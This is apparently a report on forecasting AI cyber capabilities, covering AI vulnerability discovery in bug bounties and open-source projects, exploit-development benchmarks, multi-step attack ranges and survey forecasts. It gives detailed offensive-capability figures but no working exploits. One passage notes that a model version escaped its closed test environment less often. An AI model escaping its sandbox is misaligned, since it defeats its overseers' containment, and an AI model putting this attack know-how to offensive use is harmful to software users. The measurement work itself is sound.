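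A change of pace can move a forecast by months. Suppose the best models have a 12-hour security horizon that doubles every 4.7 months. Their horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, in about eight months. At twice that pace it would take about four months, and across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace, it would take from under three months to just over six. This assumes that security ability speeds up as much as general ability, which METR's headline estimate does not establish.

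The same arithmetic may help explain why Mythos Preview came early. If Anthropic had been progressing at twice its old pace since October 2025, it would have been about six months ahead of its old trend by April 2026. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. The match could be a coincidence, because that index compares models from many developers and measures different skills. Still, a forecaster who missed a change of pace in late 2025 could easily have been off by half a year by April, and METR's evidence for the change came seven months too late to help.

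The faster pace may not last, or it may increase again. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), so keeping up even the doubled pace would require AI to contribute more and more to the research. But better models could provide that help. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the process could compound rapidly.

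People who follow AI research closely had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A further change of pace could therefore take longer to appear in the public scores that outside forecasters use.

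## What AI systems found in bug bounties and real software

The number of flaws that AI finds in real software has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising after benchmarks saturate. It also rises when people spend more on searching. Starting in late 2024, about 17 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, these discoveries gave good warning that AI could find vulnerabilities, but almost no warning about exploit development.

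### Systems built to find flaws

In November 2024 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and browsers. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source projects. Big Sleep had found and reproduced each one by itself, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

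The start-up XBOW had its automated tester compete with people on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws from outside researchers and often pay for them. In June 2025 the tester took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, which its staff reviewed beforehand to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

DARPA returned to automated bug-hunting with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist systems worked without human help to search real open-source code in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. Systems in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average task cost about $152.

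Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's 2016 contest, contained no language model. The systems of 2024 and 2025 relied heavily on general-purpose models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and mainly the scaffold was built for the task. By the summer of 2025, a forecaster could see that general-purpose models could find real flaws when specialists organized the search. It was much less clear how soon a model could do this with standard tools and a short request.

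### What a bug bounty measures

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Accepted reports and earnings are some evidence of progress, because a company that pays for a report has usually confirmed it, but both also depend on a lot besides skill.

HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points, which favours a tester that files many modest findings. When XBOW announced that it ranked first, organizations had fixed about 130 of the flaws it reported and accepted about 300 more, together roughly 41% of its submissions. Others were duplicates, unimportant or still awaiting review. Researchers also choose their own targets, and an automated system can check thousands of websites for common kinds of flaw. XBOW's rank was good evidence that AI could search widely and cheaply, but little evidence of how it would perform against well-defended software.

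People also do a lot of filtering before a report counts as a vulnerability. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes this process for the data-transfer tool, which has an estimated 30 billion installations. The project was then receiving three or four reports a week and had received almost 600 in six years. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, sometimes over several days, and judged only a small fraction to be real vulnerabilities.

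*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji, Menders and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled test built from 40 real bounties, worth between $10 and $30,485, from 25 software systems. In each task, an agent must find a flaw it hasn't been told about, exploit one it has been told about, or patch one. Pricing the tasks in dollars gives more weight to flaws that companies cared about, though a payment also reflects the company's budget.

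The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, found 12.5% of them, worth $3,720 in bounties. The best agents at patching fixed 90%. Agents did much better when they knew what to look for, and in May 2025 finding a flaw in a large program without a hint was still the hardest step for general agents.

### General agents in 2026

Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had found its 500-plus high-severity flaws in open-source software with only standard tools. Such totals can include bugs that are not security vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that in Anthropic's work with Firefox, Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 submitted, but only 22 of them, about one in five, counted as security vulnerabilities.

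That perfect record also depended on the kind of bug. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because an existing tool can reliably confirm whether one is real. With many other flaws, someone has to work out whether the program's behaviour is wrong, so false alarms are harder to remove automatically.

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. The model found almost all of them without human help after a one-paragraph request. Several hundred runs on the media software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and revealed several important flaws. One was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

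The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Professional security contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports by then, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders could later check that it had them in April, but the fingerprints can't show how serious the flaws are.

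### More findings and more spending

To look for the effect in public records, Epoch AI counted CVEs, the entries in a standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, at 21 notable organizations that had used Mythos Preview. High- and critical-severity CVEs were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These figures were likely to grow, because a flaw can take months to reach the catalogue.

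The timing fits the arrival of both Mythos Preview and a large amount of new funding. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave the model to major technology companies and over 40 other organizations to secure their software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak, added to the funding. If companies had spent as much on searches with an older model, they would probably also have found many more flaws than usual.

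A count of flaws can't be read as a measure of the model, because it also depends on how much money is spent on the search. Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost a little under $20 each and produced several dozen findings. At the same price and yield, $100 million would pay for five million runs and produce over 100,000 findings. This estimate is rough, since other programs may be easier or harder to search and partners may not have used all their credits.

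*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's May 2026 update, says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The update doesn't give the cost of either search, so the increase could reflect a better model, a longer search or both.

One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and recorded the crashes it caused. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. But Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. If both models used about the same number of tokens, running Opus 4.6 more often might have found as much for the same money. Five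 times as many runs would not find five times as many distinct bugs, however, because repeated runs find some of the same ones again.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and that it was unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on them. Anthropic itself said in its May update that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers had used one of those models, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check.

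### The objections from curl and AISLE

The best-known objection came from curl. On 11 May, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model had found a single vulnerability, of low severity. According to Epoch AI, Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found issues to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. He also cautioned, in a passage quoted by the forum user Kissaki, that curl was only one codebase and that the model might do better on others.

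Curl was a hard target because other AI tools had already searched it. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, October 2025) described one that checked code few other analysers had examined. According to a summary by daily.dev, several such tools, including Big Sleep, had found over 400 potential bugs in total, and the curl team had fixed about 50 by then. Epoch AI took the single finding in May as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

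Later events make that explanation look incomplete. The security company AISLE (2026) reported that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research and that curl's next release, in June, fixed a record 18 CVEs. AISLE's system found six of them, including a flaw over 25 years old. In October, Stenberg announced a still larger batch in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), including only the third high-severity flaw since 2021.

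| Date | Who searched | Result for curl |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | AISLE | 29 valid findings and 5 CVEs |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity vulnerability |
| June 2026 release | All researchers | 18 CVEs, 6 of them from AISLE |
| October 2026 release | All researchers | 22 vulnerabilities, 1 of them high-severity |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 reported, 5 confirmed, all low-severity |

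Many vulnerabilities clearly remained to be found in May. Either the Mythos Preview search was too brief to find them, or the model was no better at finding them than systems built by specialists. We can't tell which from the May result without knowing the number of runs and their cost. The June count is also hard to interpret, because it followed a burst of attention that the May search had provoked.

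AISLE's results show that a well-designed system can compete with the newest model. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or individual. He also credits its "team of skilled humans", so the number reflects their work as well as the software's.

AISLE also claimed, according to Epoch AI, that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE had first picked out the relevant pieces of code for the models to read, so the result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was unnecessary for finding the flaws or that the skill was already available to anyone. *BountyBench* had shown how much easier the work becomes when an agent knows about the flaw in advance. A small model might recognize a flaw in a short excerpt but never find that excerpt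 among millions of lines, or raise so many false alarms elsewhere that nobody would notice the real flaw.

AISLE argues that it gets around this by dividing a search into well-defined tasks. Its curl results give that argument some support, though AISLE also sells the system. It has strong evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only way to find serious flaws in 2026, but much weaker evidence on whether a small model could find them alone.

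### False alarms and severity ratings

Epoch AI replied to the sceptics that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities was probably that it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better. This matters because a person has to check each report. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

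Mythos Preview's severity ratings matched reviewers' judgments more closely in an early sample than in a larger, later one. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by April, and they agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% and were within one level in 98%. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

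The software's maintainers were even stricter. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The samples in these comparisons differ, and maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software. Even so, the 89% figure from April was a poor guide to the thousands of findings behind it.

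Anthropic (2026) counts a finding on its disclosure dashboard as a "true positive" if outside reviewers confirm that it is real, even if someone else had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The true-positive rate had reached 94.2% by November, but many of the findings may still have been of little use to the people who received them.

Curl's experience that month shows how this can happen. Anthropic had started OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects that ask to join. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email that disclosed 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg later reported in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified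 a vulnerability.

The figure was low partly because curl had become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He doesn't know which model the service uses, so the result may not apply to the Mythos models.

AI reports had nonetheless improved a great deal. Stenberg writes that invented and nonsensical reports had almost disappeared since the spring of 2026. Within a few months curl had received hundreds of reports, all produced with some AI involvement, though it offers no rewards. Most of them were accurate and had to be dealt with, which made the maintainers' problem harder.

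### Glasswing's results by autumn

Anthropic's dashboard tracks its open-source findings from discovery to repair. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) reported the May figures, which can be compared with those for November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
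| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings by November, up from 6% in May. The number of candidates grew by 65%, while the number that outside firms had reviewed more than tripled. Anthropic acknowledges that review was still the slowest step. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without outside review.

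VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judged these figures harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. It also noted that the ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed and that the number marked as duplicates had risen from two to over 1,600 in two months.

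KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared this critique with Anthropic's dashboard and found it only partly correct. The dashboard shows 629 patches, while the ledger shows 217. Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. The fact that few flaws were exploited is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because the programme exists to get them fixed before attackers use them.

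The duplicates are more useful for forecasting, because if other researchers had already reported many of the same flaws, the ability to find them was widespread by autumn. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to Anthropic's long wait before reporting its findings, which gives others time to report the same flaws first. That explanation also requires others to be able to find them.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

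VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs from all sources in the first ten months of the year, so Glasswing's partners reported more vulnerabilities in four months than the entire public catalogue gained in ten. Most of the partners' vulnerabilities must be in private software or be of a kind that would never get a public entry, and outsiders can't examine them. The ratio of the two figures is therefore not a useful measure of how good the model is.

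OpenAI's numbers are just as hard to compare. *Daybreak* (2026) says OpenAI's Codex Security service had scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had marked more than 500,000 as fixed. A related project, Patch the Planet, paid experts to check findings and patches before they reached open-source maintainers. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches.

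By October, maintainers' lack of time had become a limit on the number of confirmed flaws. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others could share the work, because its key maintainers were overloaded. If overworked projects adopt stricter definitions of a vulnerability, as curl has, the number of confirmed flaws could fall even as models improve.

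### How much warning the record gave

The clearest warnings about AI vulnerability discovery came before AI systems were finding flaws in large numbers. Big Sleep's discovery of a SQLite flaw was a first demonstrated case in November 2024. DARPA's finalists showed in August 2025 that systems could find real flaws without human help at a modest cost, and by October curl's maintainers were fixing dozens of bugs that AI tools had reported. A forecaster who read these results could have predicted in late 2025 that general agents would soon find many serious flaws, as Opus 4.6 did within months.

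Forecasters would have struggled to use these results to predict the month when general agents would gain this ability. Each result involved different software, a different amount of searching and a different rule for what counted, so there was no single series to extend. DARPA's rise from 37% to 86% is weak evidence of a trend because it has only two points and the tasks changed between the rounds. Public counts also arrive late. Software companies conventionally wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, so a forecaster watching the CVE catalogue might see a new skill about three months after it appeared.

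The record was misleading about exploit development. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and the model's Firefox results supported that, but the gap ended within a month. Experience with fuzzers had also suggested that the gap would last, since they had found thousands of flaws over many years without becoming able to exploit them.

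## Tests of exploit development and multi-step attacks

Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models by a much wider margin on tests of exploit development than on tests of vulnerability discovery. Much of that improvement was real, but pass-or-fail scoring made it look more sudden than it was. An outside researcher had shown in January 2026 that general models could already write exploits for a smaller target.

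### Firefox and the crash test

Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in the Firefox experiment and Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got partway in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic has since made this experiment a standard test of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of known crashes. The model must work out which crashes are useful and pick one to develop, so it can score well by returning to the same few promising flaws. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that it can exploit 98% of the flaws. The test also leaves out the browser's outer protections, so a successful exploit is not a full attack on Firefox as people use it.

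Attempts that get partway earn half marks. In Anthropic's September results, Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Mythos 5 turned nearly all of those attempts into full exploits, while Opus 5 did so in only 60% of them, so the two models differed almost entirely in the last stage of the work.

Anthropic's crash test is harder because the model has to find its own flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, so the improvement looks much larger when measured by severe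 crashes than by mild ones.

Mythos Preview succeeded on ten of 7,000 starting points, or about 0.14%. A later version of the test uses about 830 starting points, all with known crashing inputs. On that version, Mythos Preview reached the top grade on 12 targets (1.4%), Mythos 5 on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17. Because Mythos Preview's success rate was ten times as high on the new set of targets, a trend line joining the two versions would be meaningless.

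In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test and on 2% of targets in the crash test. Many of the crash-test targets may contain no flaw that allows full control, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Still, a forecast of "reliable exploit development by September 2026" would be right on the Firefox test and wrong on the crash test.

Anthropic said in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, and the word "currently" in the remark allowed for change, but readers could easily have taken it as a description of AI in general rather than of one model. Carlini and colleagues present their April results as the work of the previous month, so Anthropic probably learned within weeks of publishing the remark that the gap was closing.

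Mythos Preview could develop exploits without an expert directing it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find and exploit a serious flaw overnight, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. But it did not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not produce a working exploit.

### A result from January

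In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes a January 2026 experiment in which he asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. His own Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw, and no public exploit for it existed, so the models could not have memorized one.

Heelan gave agents running GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. The agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and an Opus 4.5 run that used the full limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30. GPT-5.2 took just over three hours to solve the hardest scenario, which cost about $150, including three other agents working on it at the same time.

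Heelan's results with Opus 4.5 seem to conflict with the near-zero Firefox score of Opus 4.6, a newer model. The most likely explanation is that QuickJS is an easier target. Heelan warns that it has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. Spending explains less of the difference, because Anthropic's Firefox runs cost roughly $10 to $20 each, not far below Heelan's spending limit.

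By January, general models could already exploit a real program with modern protections. In March one of them barely managed it on a browser engine, and in April another did it routinely. This looks more like a skill spreading from small targets to large ones than one that began in April. Heelan thought models could probably exploit the larger engines "either now or in the near future", but said that nobody could be sure without using the tokens to try.

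Heelan tested only two models, so his results showed forecasters how skilled those models were but not how fast models were improving. He also thought that CTF challenges and old vulnerabilities revealed little about whether models could exploit hard targets. He urged developers to test models on programs such as Firefox and publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they produced, even if they produced none. Anthropic's March report came close to this. It used a real browser engine and gave the cost and the number of exploits, which was two.

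### Harder public tests

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the two harder public tests, came out after Mythos Preview, and Cheng and colleagues reported the model's results on both in late May.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build an exploit that works with the engine's protections switched on. Software checks how many of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves, so a model gets credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Cheng and colleagues compared did this with the standard scaffold, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

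Since the flaws are public, a model's training data might include exploits for them. Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for one flaw where the public exploits worked only some of the time, which suggests that it did more than repeat its training data. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once privately discussed the approach that Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complex.

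ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). In the basic version, the model has two hours per flaw and the optional protections are off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. When the models could use any flaw they found, the totals rose to 226 and 36. The lower totals better measure skill at exploiting a given flaw, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

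Forecasters did have a trend they could have followed on an older test, SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop in 2025. It measures how much money a model can steal in simulation from smart contracts, small programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The amount that successive models stole doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onwards.

In the 2026 version of the test, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than any other model. The real attacks on these contracts happened after every tested model's training data ended. But the dollar trend is a poor measure of skill, because missing one rich contract can lower a model's total by millions. The trend also can't last, because doubling every 0.7 months means growing more than 100,000-fold in a year, and Mythos Preview had already taken the money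 available in the 12 contracts. The trend did show that in 2025 models were very quickly getting better at exploiting small programs.

Mythos Preview's apparent lead over Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the test. The table compares the two models using results from Anthropic and, for CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI. CyberGym, which comes from the project that led to ExploitGym, requires only an input that reproduces a known flaw.

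| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attack scenarios completed | 16.6% | 29.2% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit capabilities achieved | 40% | 69% |
| Firefox | Full exploits | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Crash test, later version | Complete control of the program | 0 targets | 12 targets |

Mythos Preview succeeds eight times as often as the other model on the Firefox test, although the two score nearly the same on CyberGym. A forecaster who followed only tests like CyberGym would have had no reason to expect such a large difference, because both models were already close to the highest score those tests allow. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its scores also show a smaller difference than a count of full exploits does.

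### Whole attacks

Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on long attacks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench gives credit only if a model completes a scenario from start to finish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, according to their developers' reports, as did GPT-5.3-Codex. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in the spring and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Irregular told Epoch AI that the figures from different developers are comparable.

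AISI reports that in the tests where Mythos Preview first completed its 32-step cyber range, "The Last Ones", the model finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its skill with that equipment. AISI reported in May that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts. An early checkpoint of Mythos 5 did not complete it, though it matched Mythos Preview's success rate of six in ten on "The Last Ones" and was better at writing Firefox exploits. A newer model can therefore be better at writing exploits and still do worse on a particular attack.

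Nobody defended either network. AISI's systems recorded suspicious activity, but nothing was done to stop the agent. In a third range, "Doing Life", AISI added basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, but still did not actively respond to attacks. No model had completed this range by June, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

Active defenders could make a large difference. Heelan points out that an agent can search for an exploit offline but has to find its way through a network while the defenders watch. Success at exploit development is therefore limited evidence that an agent can carry out a whole attack.

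Heelan suggests watching whether AI models can do the job of the engineers who keep large online services running, because these engineers, like intruders, work on live systems where a wrong command can do permanent damage. If companies began selling general models that could do this job alone, he would expect the same models to be able to automate much of an intrusion. In January, he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

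### Why steady progress can look sudden

Success on a 32-step attack can seem to appear even more suddenly than success on a ten-step exploit, for the same reason. If every step must succeed and the model completes each one independently with probability *p*, its chance of finishing is *p*^32.

| Reliability per step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of finishing | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
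|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% | 1% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 73% | Almost zero |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 97% makes the model eleven times as likely to finish the attack. The size of that increase is less surprising given that the failure rate at each step falls from 10% to 3%, a drop of more than two-thirds.

AISI's averages allow a rough check of this arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the first failure ends the attempt, the average number of completed steps is *p*(1 − *p*^32)/(1 − *p*). Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%. By this estimate, the failure rate per step only halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from none to three in ten.

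The formula predicts a higher completion rate than either model achieved. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 21% of its attempts, and at that rate the model had only a 9% chance of failing all ten, as it did. It predicts 46% for Mythos Preview, which finished 30%. With ten attempts each, chance could explain both results. Alternatively, the later steps may be harder, which would let models get a long way on average without finishing.

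Real attacks also break the assumption of independence in other ways. One very hard step can stop every attempt, even if the model is reliable on the others. The model's completion rate then stays at zero while it improves on the other steps, and jumps once it can get past the hard one. The attempts that stopped at step 21 of "Doing Life" fit this pattern.

Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. A failed step then uses up tokens instead of ending the attack, which is one reason larger token budgets help so much on AISI's ranges. On a defended network, however, a noisy mistake at step 5 may alert someone who blocks step 6. Failures can also share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the network at the start may fail at many later steps, while one with a good plan may complete nearly all of them.

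A score near zero is weak reassurance. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. A model that is 90% reliable at each step would usually fail all ten attempts. At Opus 4.6's price of $85 a run, it would cost about $2,500 per completed attack, compared with $2,000 for an expert paid $100 an hour. So a model could score zero and already be nearly as cheap as an expert, as long as its failures had no other consequences.

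If every attempt stops at the same place, more attempts may not help, and the model may need to improve before it can succeed. Evaluators can distinguish this from a case where attempts stop at different places by publishing how far each one got. Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at "The Last Ones", for example, but the step counts showed that it was already getting halfway through.

### Results since September

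OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applies the label to a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new attacks on "many well-protected systems" without human guidance. A single demonstration would not meet this definition, because it requires both discovery and exploit development across many systems.

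GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It reached the maximum score on ExploitBench less than four months after Cheng and colleagues described the benchmark as a new, harder test, whereas Cybench lasted about 18 months. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra has exploited between 61% and 71% of the flaws it could, which leaves less room for improvement than the 42.4% score implies. OpenAI blocked exploit creation for ordinary users at launch, so the model had this skill before most customers could use it.

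Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, from September, produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. Between April and September, the Mythos models improved at exploiting flaws, but their scores for finding them barely changed.

That may have changed in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its closed test environment, though the second finding concerns its behaviour more than its skill. The model's lower price may matter as much to a forecaster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April. For an attempt that uses the same number of input tokens, the input cost is now about a third of what it was, so the cost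 per success would fall even if the model were no better.

OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is one of two models that solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Seven months earlier, a model completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Models have improved at some parts of an attack but not others. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on both network attacks and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading defences it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 53% in February. If Irregular kept its challenges comparable, models got no better at evading defences during seven months in which their other skills improved rapidly. A forecaster who used the trend in exploitation scores to predict evasion scores would have been badly wrong.

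Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's "Critical" rating if "well-protected" means less than fully hardened. It is also another score of zero on a difficult task with many layers. The flat evasion scores are some reason to think a real obstacle remains, but we can't tell from them how long it will last.

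## What surveys and forecasting platforms predicted

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered an online survey about how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. They expected rapid progress, and their median forecast was roughly right on most benchmarks. But on Cybench, the only security benchmark in the survey, the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

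### Five benchmarks, one large miss

AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) presents the questions and early results. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the final scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score in late 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
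|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Where the table gives two scores for late 2024, the higher one is for o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. A RE-Bench score of 1.0 matches an engineer's reference solution, and the scores are not percentages.

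The Cybench forecast was too low by 20 percentage points, the largest underestimate, followed by the OSWorld forecast at about 13. The Cybench error also stands out in log-odds, at 1.0 compared with 0.6 for OSWorld.

Some of the accuracy elsewhere was luck. For FrontierMath, the median of the forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was below the 24% that o3 then scored, and the median of those made afterwards was too high. These errors nearly cancelled out when the two groups were pooled.

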